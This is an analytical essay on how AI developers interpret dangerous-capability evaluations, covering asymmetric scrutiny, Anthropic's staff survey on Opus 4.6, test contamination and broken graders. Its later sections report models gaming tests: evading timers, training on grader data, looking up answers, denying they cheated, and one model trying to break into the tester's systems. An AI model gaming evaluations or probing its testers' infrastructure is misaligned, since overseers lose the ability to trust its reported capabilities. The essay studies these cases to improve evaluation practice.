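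Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, considers stricter significance levels, preregistration, sensitivity analyses and giving up the standard framework of error rates. A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation under different reasonable choices. For an AI test, the developer would report the score with and without the disputed questions, so readers could see whether the warning depended on them.

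### The argument and its weakest premise

The case against explaining away warnings comes down to this:

1. A "safe" verdict is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous model would probably have received a different one.
2. The verdict depends on how the developer responds to a score as well as on the score.
3. This developer would probably have found a reason to dismiss an alarm even if the model had been dangerous.
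4. Therefore its "safe" verdict is weak evidence, even if the model happens to be safe.

The first premise follows from Bayes' rule, and developers' own procedures confirm the second. The third is more debatable because it is a claim about what a particular company would have done, and it isn't true of every company on every occasion. OpenAI, for example, restricted Astra while its cyber capabilities were still in doubt. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman noted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. The companies were relying on safeguards to keep those models safe, so they had much less need to explain an alarm away.

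Outsiders often can't tell which kind of developer they are dealing with, and this hurts the careful ones. If a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be the selective one from the table or one that dismisses every alarm, a "safe" verdict leaves a 13.9 percent chance of danger. That is about twice the chance if the reader knew the developer was selective. A developer that accepts true alarms would therefore gain by letting outsiders verify that it does.

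### If all results need interpretation

A more basic objection is that every score needs interpretation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concedes that capability thresholds can be quite abstract. Anyone applying a threshold about "meaningfully" increasing an amateur's ability to cause severe harm must first decide how much is meaningful and which weapons count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) says that people generally regard evaluation as an immature science, or even an art. If judgment is unavoidable, it can seem arbitrary to trust the judgments a developer made before the test and distrust the ones it made afterwards.

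Mayo addresses a general form of this objection in *Excursion 4 Objectivity and Auditing* (2018), a later part of her book. According to what she calls the "dirty hands" argument, all conclusions are subjective because they depend on discretionary choices in test design, which may reflect the designers' beliefs and aims. She argues that this wrongly assumes nobody can examine how those choices affected the conclusion. Someone might choose a test too weak to detect a risk because they would rather not find it or because they ran out of money, but in either case other people can calculate how weak the test was. Similarly, Americans weigh themselves in pounds by convention, but the reading on the scale still depends on how much they weigh.

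No test result forces a conclusion by itself, but that doesn't make every interpretation equally good. We should judge a way of interpreting results by how often it would clear a dangerous model, and judgments made in advance can do badly by that standard too. Mayo accepts that stating a hypothesis beforehand does not rule out bias, and that researchers can sometimes use the same data both to arrive at a claim and to test it stringently.

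A developer that suspects leaked questions raised a model's score can test that explanation by rescoring the model without them. If the score stays above the warning line, the explanation fails. But if the developer argues from the written test alone that novices lack hands-on skill, no score on that test could show the argument is wrong.

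## Checking high scores harder than low ones

Asymmetric scrutiny means checking unwelcome results, usually high scores, for errors more thoroughly than welcome ones. Rescoring a model without leaked test questions is a fair check. But a developer that makes such checks only when a score is high will report scores that are too low on average, even if every correction is right.

### How correct corrections produce a wrong average

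Suppose a model's true score on a test is 50, which is also the warning line. The test is noisy and gives 40, 50 or 60 with equal chance. The average is 50, and the model scores above the line one time in three.

Now suppose the developer audits the result only when it is 60. The audit finds the error 80 percent of the time, and the developer then reports 50. The average report becomes

(40 + 50 + 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60) / 3 ≈ 47.3,

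and the chance of a report above the line falls from one in three to one in fifteen. If the developer audits the 40s just as carefully, the average returns to 50:

(0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 + 50 + 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60) / 3 = 50.

The bias in the one-sided version comes entirely from the unchecked 40s, and a better audit of the 60s increases the bias. An audit that finds every error in the 60s lowers the average to 46.7, while one that finds a fifth of them lowers it only to 49.3. An outsider who checked the developer's corrections one by one would find nothing wrong with them.

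The effect on safety is easier to see with two models on either side of the line, a harmless one with a true score of 45 and a dangerous one with a true score of 55. As before, the test scores a model ten points too high a third of the time, ten points too low a third of the time, and correctly the rest of the time.

| Scores the developer audits | Harmless model reported above the line | Dangerous model reported below the line |
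|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Only those above the line | 1 in 15 | 1 in 3 |
| Only those below the line | 1 in 3 | 1 in 15 |
| All | 1 in 15 | 1 in 15 |

Auditing only high scores removes most false alarms about the harmless model, but the test still misses the dangerous model as often as before. A developer with time to audit only the high scores or only the low ones might still choose the high ones if nearly all its models were harmless. If one model in five is dangerous, as in the earlier examples, auditing the low scores is better whenever a missed danger is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

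### Which way elicitation errors push a score

These examples assume that a test is as likely to overstate a model's ability as to understate it. Elicitation errors usually make the score too low. A model can easily fail to show an ability it has because the prompt was unclear, it lacked a tool or it got only one attempt, but it is much harder for a model to show an ability it doesn't have. So an objection that the testers elicited a model badly usually implies that the model is more capable than its score suggests.

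Changing the scaffold can make a large difference to a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a task in which the model had to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about eight hours to reach a 200-fold speedup and about forty hours to reach a 300-fold speedup. The model's best speedup was 190-fold with the company's standard scaffold, just short of the eight-hour mark, and 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, well past the forty-hour mark.

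Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then revised it to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. METR measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51 on a set of machine-learning research tasks. When Anthropic later ran those tasks, Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 scored only 0.24. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but the tester seems to have affected the score far more than the model did.

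Small improvements also matter when a score is close to a threshold. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of 45 hard programming problems, slightly below the threshold of 22.5. On the full set of 500 problems, a prompt that told the model to use its tools more and write its own tests raised its score from 80.8 to 81.4 percent, or about three problems. Anthropic had already adopted the safeguards that crossing the threshold would require, so the result didn't affect whether they were in place. Still, a shortfall of about one problem is too small to be reassuring until someone has tried the better prompt on the 45 problems.

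Human trials have the same weakness. Anthropic had PhD-level experts write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those helped by Opus 4.6 had three days and scored 0.52 on average, while those helped by its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had four days and scored 0.61. Anthropic acknowledged in its detailed results that the time limits might explain some of the difference. In its summary, it cited the new model's lower score and the critical errors remaining in the protocols as grounds for judging the model below its higher biological threshold, without mentioning the shorter time limit. The critical errors may have been reason enough, but a developer that checked welcome results as carefully as unwelcome ones would have corrected for the time limit or left the comparison out.

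Some elicitation errors do inflate scores. Testers may give hints that a real attacker would not have. OpenAI, for example, has not counted its models as able to break into realistic practice networks when testers had to supply the solver code. A scaffold can also be unrealistic, for instance if its designers built it around the test's questions. This objection is weaker when the scaffold is merely new, since users may soon have something similar. Anthropic took the 427-fold speedup as a sign that current tools were holding the model back, rather than dismissing it because of the scaffold.

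Repeated attempts can also inflate a score. A model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The higher figure is fair for programmers, who can often run their code to find the attempt that works, but not for a novice who can't tell which answer to trust.

Sometimes repeating a test improves the score only by luck. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from April 2026, finished optimising some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a better time. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as its new best, although the typical time was about 7.58.

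Models also cheat. In one test of training speed, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had moved the work outside the part of the program that the test timed. In a forecasting test, the model found the grader's data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these attempts, and its staff reviewed every top-scoring attempt by hand. Reviewing only the top scores by hand is one-sided but fairly reasonable, because Anthropic reports the best attempt on several of these tests, so a single undetected cheat could determine the result. Automated checks screened all attempts for cheating, refusals and broken tools. The remaining risk is that a broken tool spoiled what would have been the best attempt and the automated checks missed it.

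### Why people check bad news harder

Psychologists have studied this habit outside AI. In an experiment summarised by Decision Science News in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) said they were testing people for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. Some were told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, which was bad news for people who thought green meant healthy. They waited longer than the others before accepting the result, were more likely to repeat the test and rated it as less accurate.

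In another of their experiments, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unflattering, and could stop whenever they had made up their minds. According to a description quoted by Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept turning over cards, looking for something nice to say, while people who disliked him turned over a few and stopped. Both groups could reach the conclusion they preferred without misreading a card.

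A study by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) shows that people also judge a method by its result. They gave each of 48 students, half of them in favour of capital punishment and half against, two invented studies of whether it deters murder. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they introduced the death penalty. The other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Half the students read that the before-and-after comparison had found a deterrent effect and the comparison of neighbours had not, and the other half read the reverse. On average, students on both sides thought the study supporting their own view was better conducted and more convincing, whichever method it used.

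Both methods have weaknesses. Other things may have changed in a state when it introduced the death penalty, and neighbouring states differ in more than their laws. A student who wanted to reject either study could find a real fault in it. Someone who wanted to reject an AI test result could too, because AI tests nearly always have some ambiguous questions or unrealistic conditions.

According to Edwards and Smith (1996), Lord, Ross and Lepper suggested that people scrutinise arguments that conflict with their beliefs and accept at face value those that fit. Edwards and Smith call this disconfirmation bias. In their own experiments, people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and came up with more objections to them.

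Part of this may be rational. Most people have no reason to suspect an enzyme deficiency, so a test strip that showed one was surprising as well as unwelcome, and surprising results deserve more checking. But this only justifies checking results according to how unexpected they are. If a developer's last model scored 55 and the new one is larger and better trained, a score of 45 is more suspicious than one of 65, even though 45 is the score everybody hoped for.

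These experiments mostly tested students making judgments alone, and a company can organise its staff to do better. Kunda's (1990) review of motivated reasoning argues that people who want to be accurate put in more effort and choose the methods they consider most appropriate, whereas people who want a particular conclusion choose the methods most likely to produce it. A reviewer whose job is to find mistakes in either direction has a reason to want accuracy. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a separate internal team critique the staff's findings before it made its determination, but the survey it relied on most was checked in only one direction.

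### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached the capability threshold then called AI R&D-4. A model would reach it by being able to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests that could have ruled this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

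In the survey, eleven people thought it unlikely that three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools would make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and three thought it likely. Two thought the model could already replace such a researcher.

Anthropic then contacted all five people who had given the higher answers. It explained that several of them had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with those, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it had done very little for their own productivity. Anthropic said that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 of 16. In its risk report later that month, Anthropic wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined",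 and judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated research to be very low.

The explanation is plausible, since someone who thinks a model can't manage a week's work presumably doesn't think it can replace a researcher. But Anthropic found conflicting answers from only "several" of the five and contacted all of them, while it reported no follow-up with the other eleven, whose answers could also have conflicted. Estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent. A person who reported a 700 percent gain and still thought replacement unlikely may have had an unusually strict idea of what replacement meant.

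The follow-up also gave Anthropic a reason to doubt the answers it had not checked. If all five people misunderstood the question or answered too hastily, the question was probably confusing, and some of the eleven may have misread it in the other direction. Their answers are like the 40s in the example at the start, and Anthropic did not change them.

Anthropic had not set a cutoff for the survey beforehand, but it did say that it would expect a model at the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses" across most or all of its research areas. Five affirmative responses out of 16 might well have fallen short of that. Anthropic could have kept all the original answers and argued that five were too few. That would have been more convincing than a unanimous result obtained by questioning only the people who disagreed.

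Anthropic also had less to gain from the negative answer than developers usually do. If Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold, it would have needed a level of security it already had and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Anthropic prepared a report to that standard anyway, because it was unsure whether the model had reached the threshold. It called its argument "more tenuous than for any previous model" and published the original split of 11, 3 and 2. Outsiders could not otherwise have known that the follow-up had changed anything, since the risk report gave only the unanimous version.

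The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model but was alarmed that it had based the decision on a staff survey. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he wrote that the system for making such decisions had broken down, though he considered every other company's system worse.

### METR's review

In May 2026 METR published a review of the part of the risk report that covered automated research. Anthropic had shown METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, and could have vetoed the review's publication.

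METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reveals that one of the five people never directly said the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". If so, the answer is unusable rather than negative. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which one participant had not directly answered the question and the other fifteen put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up.

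Even 16 clear answers would have shown little, because the lowest option on the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model could soon replace a researcher, they would all have chosen that option. METR considered this a significant problem for a report that called the risk very low, and recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent or letting people write in any percentage.

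METR also thought that the wording might have encouraged low answers. The survey's title identified its subject as "ASL 4", the next level of safeguards in Anthropic's policy, and staff read in the opening that their answers would be a main input on whether to rule that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so staff learned which answer the company expected before giving their own.

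The survey asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, a word Anthropic left out of the risk report. METR called this a slight overstatement of the results. The omission matters because, according to Anthropic's system card, some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with powerful enough scaffolding and tools.

METR worried that staff might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a follow-up conversation than in a survey, but it classed the problem as minor and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It was more concerned that Anthropic had relied on staff opinion at all, because METR's own trials had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. Those programmers overrated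 the AI, so poor judgment among Anthropic's staff would not necessarily have made Opus 4.6 look weaker than it was. Even without pressure, the follow-up would have biased the total if Anthropic held it only with the people who gave high answers.

METR also pointed out that a model could speed up AI research dramatically without replacing researchers entirely, for example by running all the experiments while humans chose the direction. Even a perfect survey about whether the model could replace researchers would not have ruled out such a speedup.

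METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on evidence from outside the risk report, including its own tests and the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating any key field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's original evidence. By August 2026 Anthropic was reporting signs that its models were getting better at automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), but that does not show that Anthropic had misjudged Opus 4.6 in February.

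METR released two versions of its review and recommended that people read the original, which covers the risk report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version drops the objections about the missing answer and the word "modest", because METR expected Anthropic to correct both. The other criticisms are the same in both versions, since rewording the report could not change how Anthropic had run the survey.

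### The next survey

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four thought there was a 50 percent chance that three months of work on scaffolding would produce one. A similar share had given high answers about Opus 4.6 before the follow-up. Anthropic called the results consistent with the model not being such a replacement. By then the survey mattered less to the determination, which Anthropic based mainly on its experience using the model in daily work.

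In *Claude Mythos: The System Card*, Mowshowitz objected to the phrase "consistent with". He argued that Anthropic should have asked whether the results were inconsistent with the model being a replacement, and that they did not seem inconsistent. A split of five against thirteen could easily occur whether or not the model was a replacement, especially if people disagreed about what counts as one.

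This time Anthropic left the high answers as they were, but said it suspected the numbers "would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6. It did not consider whether talking to the people who had given low answers might have raised the numbers.

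## Contaminated and faulty tests as reasons to discount a score

A high score is weaker evidence of danger if the model had already seen the answers, or if it could pass the tasks without the skill they were meant to measure. Both problems are common, so a developer that discounts a score for either reason will often be right that the fault exists. The developer still has to work out how many points the fault added, and whether the model would have crossed the warning line without them.

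### How models come to see the answers

Developers train models on text from the web, and many tests are on the web too. SWE-bench Verified, a general coding benchmark, takes its tasks from real faults in 12 open-source Python projects, and many developers train models on open-source code. Hacking tests have a similar problem. Cybench takes its 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges from past competitions, in which competitors had to find a secret string, the flag, in a vulnerable system. Organisers and competitors often post write-ups afterwards explaining how to solve each challenge.

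A model with web access can also find an answer during the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old test logs and found that GPT-5 had downloaded a write-up of a Cybench challenge, searched it for text in the format of a flag and submitted the result. This can happen even with a test that is newer than the model. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, leak through academic papers, blog posts and pages on the code-sharing site GitHub. A model taking the test can then find them in its search results.

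Restricting web access helps, but it is easy to get wrong. Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* describes a test whose testers blocked most of the web but left open a few sites for software packages. One was GitHub, which let Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reach the solutions. Some leaks don't involve the web. CAISI discovered that models had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file accidentally left within their reach.

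### Ways of detecting contamination

Test-makers sometimes put a long random code, called a marker string, in every file of a test. Developers can then remove any document containing the code from their training data, and anyone can check whether the trained model can reproduce it. A model that does was almost certainly trained on it. But a write-up of the test's solutions on a hacker's blog won't contain the code, so a model can learn the solutions without being trained on the code.

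Developers can also search the training data for long runs of words that match a test question. This catches copies that lack a marker, but it misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders usually can't run this search, because developers rarely publish their training data.

Outsiders can ask a model what it remembers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes having GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went, while another model judged how much specific detail they revealed. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a task's ID. This method misses a model that benefits from a solution it can't recite. It can also overstate how much contamination affected a score, since a model that recites a solution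 might have solved the task anyway.

Testers can also reword the questions, changing the names and numbers so that a memorised answer is wrong, and see how far the score falls. But a model that has memorised the method will still pass, and the new wording may make a question harder or easier.

The most convincing check is to test the model on tasks written after its training ended. For *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in elite hacking competitions. It finished 25th in one of the hardest of that year, ahead of 93 percent of the humans. Memorised write-ups can't explain a result in a live contest. But new tasks are expensive to write and don't stay new for long, and a warning line set for one group of tasks may not suit another.

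Finally, a developer that knows which tasks have leaked can compare the model's scores on leaked and clean tasks. This requires no new tasks, but it misses any leak the developer doesn't know about and leaves fewer tasks to judge the model by.

### A clean score below the line

Suppose a hacking test has 100 tasks and a warning line of 55 percent. Thirty of the tasks have public solutions. The model solves 27 of those 30 and 35 of the other 70, for an overall score of 62 percent. The developer argues that only the 70 clean tasks should count, and reports a score of 50 percent, below the line.

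The gap between 90 percent on the exposed tasks and 50 percent on the clean ones is too large to be luck. But 70 tasks are not many. If they are a sample of all the similar tasks someone could have written, the standard error of the clean score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 70) ≈ 0.06,

and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 38 to 62 percent. A model that could solve exactly 55 percent of such tasks in the long run would solve 35 or fewer of these 70 about 24 percent of the time. The developer would need about 385 clean tasks before a score of 50 percent put the whole interval below the line.

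The original 62 percent was uncertain too, with an interval from about 52 to 72 percent, so neither score shows whether the model is above or below the 55 percent line. That favours keeping the warning, since the line is a precaution.

The 70 clean tasks may also be harder than the other 30, perhaps because more people solve the easy challenges and write them up. The developer set its line of 55 percent for all 100 tasks, so it needs to know how the model would have scored on the full test if it had never seen a solution. The model solved 35 clean tasks, so it would have to solve 20 of the other 30 unaided to reach the line. If the exposed tasks are as hard as the clean ones, it would solve about 15 and score 50 percent. If they are easier and it would have solved 24, it would score 59 percent and the warning would stand.

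A model trained before the solutions were published can help tell these possibilities apart. If that model also did much better on the exposed tasks, difficulty probably explains much of the gap. Success rates from the original human competition would help in the same way.

When the leak happened during the test, the developer's better option is to block it and let the model try again. Anthropic did this after finding 11 cases in which a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had reached a BrowseComp answer in an unintended way. With the leaks removed, the model still solved 8 of the 11, and its score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. The test has 1,266 questions, according to The Decoder, so counting all 11 as failures would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. The same check would work for a hacking test, but not for solutions the model memorised in training, because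 it would still remember them on a second attempt.

### When a memorised answer is still dangerous

An attacker can use a model's answer whether the model worked it out or remembered it. If the model learned from a published protocol how to rescue a failed laboratory step, it can still explain that step to a novice even after the developer removes the question from the score.

The strength of this objection depends on whether the model learned the biology behind a question, which it could use to help someone, or only that the answer is C. Rewording the question is a fairly good way to tell.

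How much contamination matters also depends on the threat. It matters least when the worry is unskilled people making known weapons, as with OpenAI's High threshold for biology, because the model would mainly be putting existing knowledge into a usable form. Novices could in principle look up the same information themselves, but much of their difficulty is probably in finding scattered sources and working out which to trust.

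In cybersecurity, contamination matters less for attacks on known vulnerabilities that system owners haven't fixed, since real attackers can look up public exploits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models open internet access in its cyber tests because a capable human attacker would have it. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* is more restrictive, allowing only package installation and approved sites. On CVE-Bench, where a model must exploit a known vulnerability in a web application, CAISI lets the model download the application's source code but not look up exploit code. The rule is sensible for measuring skill, but it makes the test less like an attack in which the exploit is already public.

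Contamination matters much more when the harm would require something new, such as an original weapon design or a vulnerability nobody has found. A model that passed a test from memory may fail at such a task, because no one has published the solution. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that many hacking tests depend on documented vulnerabilities, artificial targets or known solutions. Irregular's own test, FrontierCyber, has models attack current, commonly used systems with their normal defences in place. Models still have low success rates on it, but when one succeeds, a leaked answer is a much less plausible explanation.

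In the example with 100 tasks, the 62 percent score might therefore better indicate how much the model could help someone repeat known attacks, while the 50 percent score would better indicate whether it could find new ones. A developer that drops the 30 exposed tasks should say which ability it wants to measure.

### Broken tasks and graders

A test can also give a wrong score when nothing has leaked. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes two conditions for a sound test of models that use tools to carry out tasks. Task validity means that a model can complete a task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader marks an attempt as successful if and only if the model completed the task.

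They turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular tests, most of them general ones. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench. Some of the faults were large:

| Test | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and a model that does nothing passes them | A model that does nothing scores 38% |
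| SWE-Lancer, coding | Models can overwrite the files that grade them | A model can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench, low-level code | The grader varies the numbers in its inputs but not their shape or layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench, hacking | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | Scores 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Websites changed after the test came out, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One model's score 28 points too low |

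The CVE-Bench fault was in the grading of an attack in which a hacker makes a database pause and learns its contents from the delays. The grader checked only whether the command to pause, SLEEP, appeared in the database's log. A model could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never ran it. A developer whose model had crossed a warning line on that version of the test would have had a strong reason to discount the score.

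The checklist is still in use. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to a test of scientific research and identifies the lack of a human baseline as the main remaining gap.

SWE-bench Verified had faults that pushed scores in both directions. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older test and keeping 500. It isn't a dangerous capability evaluation, but OpenAI describes tracking coding progress as an important part of its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI had wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

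OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the grader required the programmer to write the fix in an unnecessarily specific way, and in 18.8 percent it checked for features that the task description hadn't mentioned. One grader required a function called get_annotation, but the description never mentioned that name.

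About 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the test, are faulty, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84 percent. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them required a setting called edit_only that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it knew of the setting from the software's release notes. Strict graders made models look worse at coding while contamination made them look better, so a developer that corrected only for contamination would have reported scores that were too low.

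OpenAI's audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it could find graders that were too strict but would mostly miss those that were too lenient. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found models could pass 5.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct fix.

Which kind of fault matters depends on what the developer wants to conclude. Leaked answers normally raise a model's score, so they weaken the case that it has a dangerous capability but not the case that it lacks one. Overly strict grading weakens the case that the model lacks the capability, because it lowers the score. In the summary of its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged the model to be below its higher biological threshold partly because it still had several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Claude Mythos 5.1. Contamination wouldn't undermine that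 argument, but a grader that had marked good answers as wrong would.

### Models that cheat

Models also exploit faulty tests without anyone asking them to. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports that, in CAISI's logs, models passed by cheating in at least 4.8 percent of attempts on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench and at least 0.3 percent on Cybench. Removing those passes would lower the average scores by the same number of percentage points, which could decide a close case on CVE-Bench but rarely would on Cybench. These averages can hide differences between models. CAISI found only o3 and GPT-5 successfully looking up Cybench answers, so a developer would need the figure for its own model.

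Some cheating is itself evidence of a dangerous ability. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to freeze a server by exploiting a specified vulnerability. Instead it sent the server endless random data until the server stopped responding. CAISI hadn't yet told models that they had to use the specified vulnerability. The attempt doesn't show that GPT-4o could exploit the vulnerability, but it does show that GPT-4o could attack a server by overwhelming it with data.

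AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a more alarming example. AISI had accidentally made a hacking task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside server to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against weaker security. Marking the task as failed would be correct, but a developer judging how well the model can hack should not ignore the attempt.

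Every model in AISI's analysis tried to cheat at least sometimes. Attempts are much more common than successes, so a high rate of attempts doesn't by itself justify lowering a score. AISI staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results and, to the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. Asking the models whether they had cheated would not have been enough, because they didn't consistently admit it.

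Developers don't always make clear how much a correction changed a result. In its December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI said some hacking results differed slightly from those it had published before because it had updated its method. It added that it had not seen o1 cheat on these tasks the way o1-preview had. The explanation doesn't separate the effect of the cheating from the effect of the new method.

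The way testers count cheating can greatly change a result. METR (2026) tried in June 2026 to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a human would take, that the model completes half the time. METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave about 11 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the longest tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

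Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a success can overstate a model's ability, but counting it as a failure can understate it, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. A developer free to choose among the three rules after seeing the results could have reported almost any level of ability. METR published the results under all three and considered none of them a robust measurement.

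METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That seems reasonable, but it made the conclusion depend partly on results supplied by the model's developer.

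## The objection that a passed test does not show real-world danger

A developer can accept that a high score is accurate and still argue that it is no cause for alarm, because passing a test is a long way from carrying out an attack. The argument usually goes like this:

1. The test measures one ability, X, such as answering written questions about failed experiments.
2. Causing harm takes both X and something else, Y, such as the practical skill to make the experiments work.
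3. The model has not shown that it can supply Y.
4. Therefore the high score is not alarming.

The first three statements are often true, but the conclusion does not follow from them, because an attacker who faced two obstacles may now face only one. Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 40 percent chance of having X, and that a model with X has a 50 percent chance of also having Y. The chance that it has both is 20 percent. If the model passes a perfect test of X, that chance becomes

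P(X and Y) / P(X) = 0.2 / 0.4 = 50 percent,

although nobody has learned anything about Y.

The developer might answer that Y is much less likely than that. If only 5 percent of models with X also had Y, a pass would raise the chance of danger from 2 to 5 percent, which the developer might accept. But then the test never mattered much, since a fail would only have lowered the chance from 2 percent to zero. If a model is safe because it lacks Y, the developer should have said so, and tested for Y, before the model passed.

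### What a score measures

In psychology, a "construct" is something that cannot be observed directly, such as intelligence. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct people want to draw conclusions about. A troubleshooting test could be a valid measure of what a model knows about laboratory work but a poor measure of how much the model would help a novice. Whether a test is valid therefore depends on what people want to conclude from it.

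Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that treating a benchmark score as a measure of capability assumes a theory of what capability is, and that AI researchers often leave that theory unstated. Most researchers average the results, which assumes that all questions are equally informative. Jo and Wilson describe an alternative from educational testing that splits capability into separate skills. For example, working out 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, while a problem that can be solved in several ways may require only one of several skills.

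The objection reasonably assumes that an attack requires several skills, but it also assumes that the model must have all of them, when an attacker may already have some. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, and adds that frontier models could accelerate them. Those programmes presumably have laboratories and trained staff, so a model that lacks practical skills could still help them. The objection is more convincing for novices, who may lack those skills and struggle to learn them from a chatbot.

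"The model has not shown Y" can also mean that nobody looked hard enough. Meta once concluded from its own hacking tests that a model lacked dangerous capabilities. According to Stein-Perlman's June 2025 review, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5 to 100 percent. The model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta's tests were not good evidence of that.

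### Why a low score used to be reassuring

If a high score is such weak evidence of danger, the developer needs to explain why it cited low scores as evidence of safety. One reasonable explanation is that the harm requires several abilities, so a model that fails a test of one lacks something necessary, while a model that passes may still lack another.

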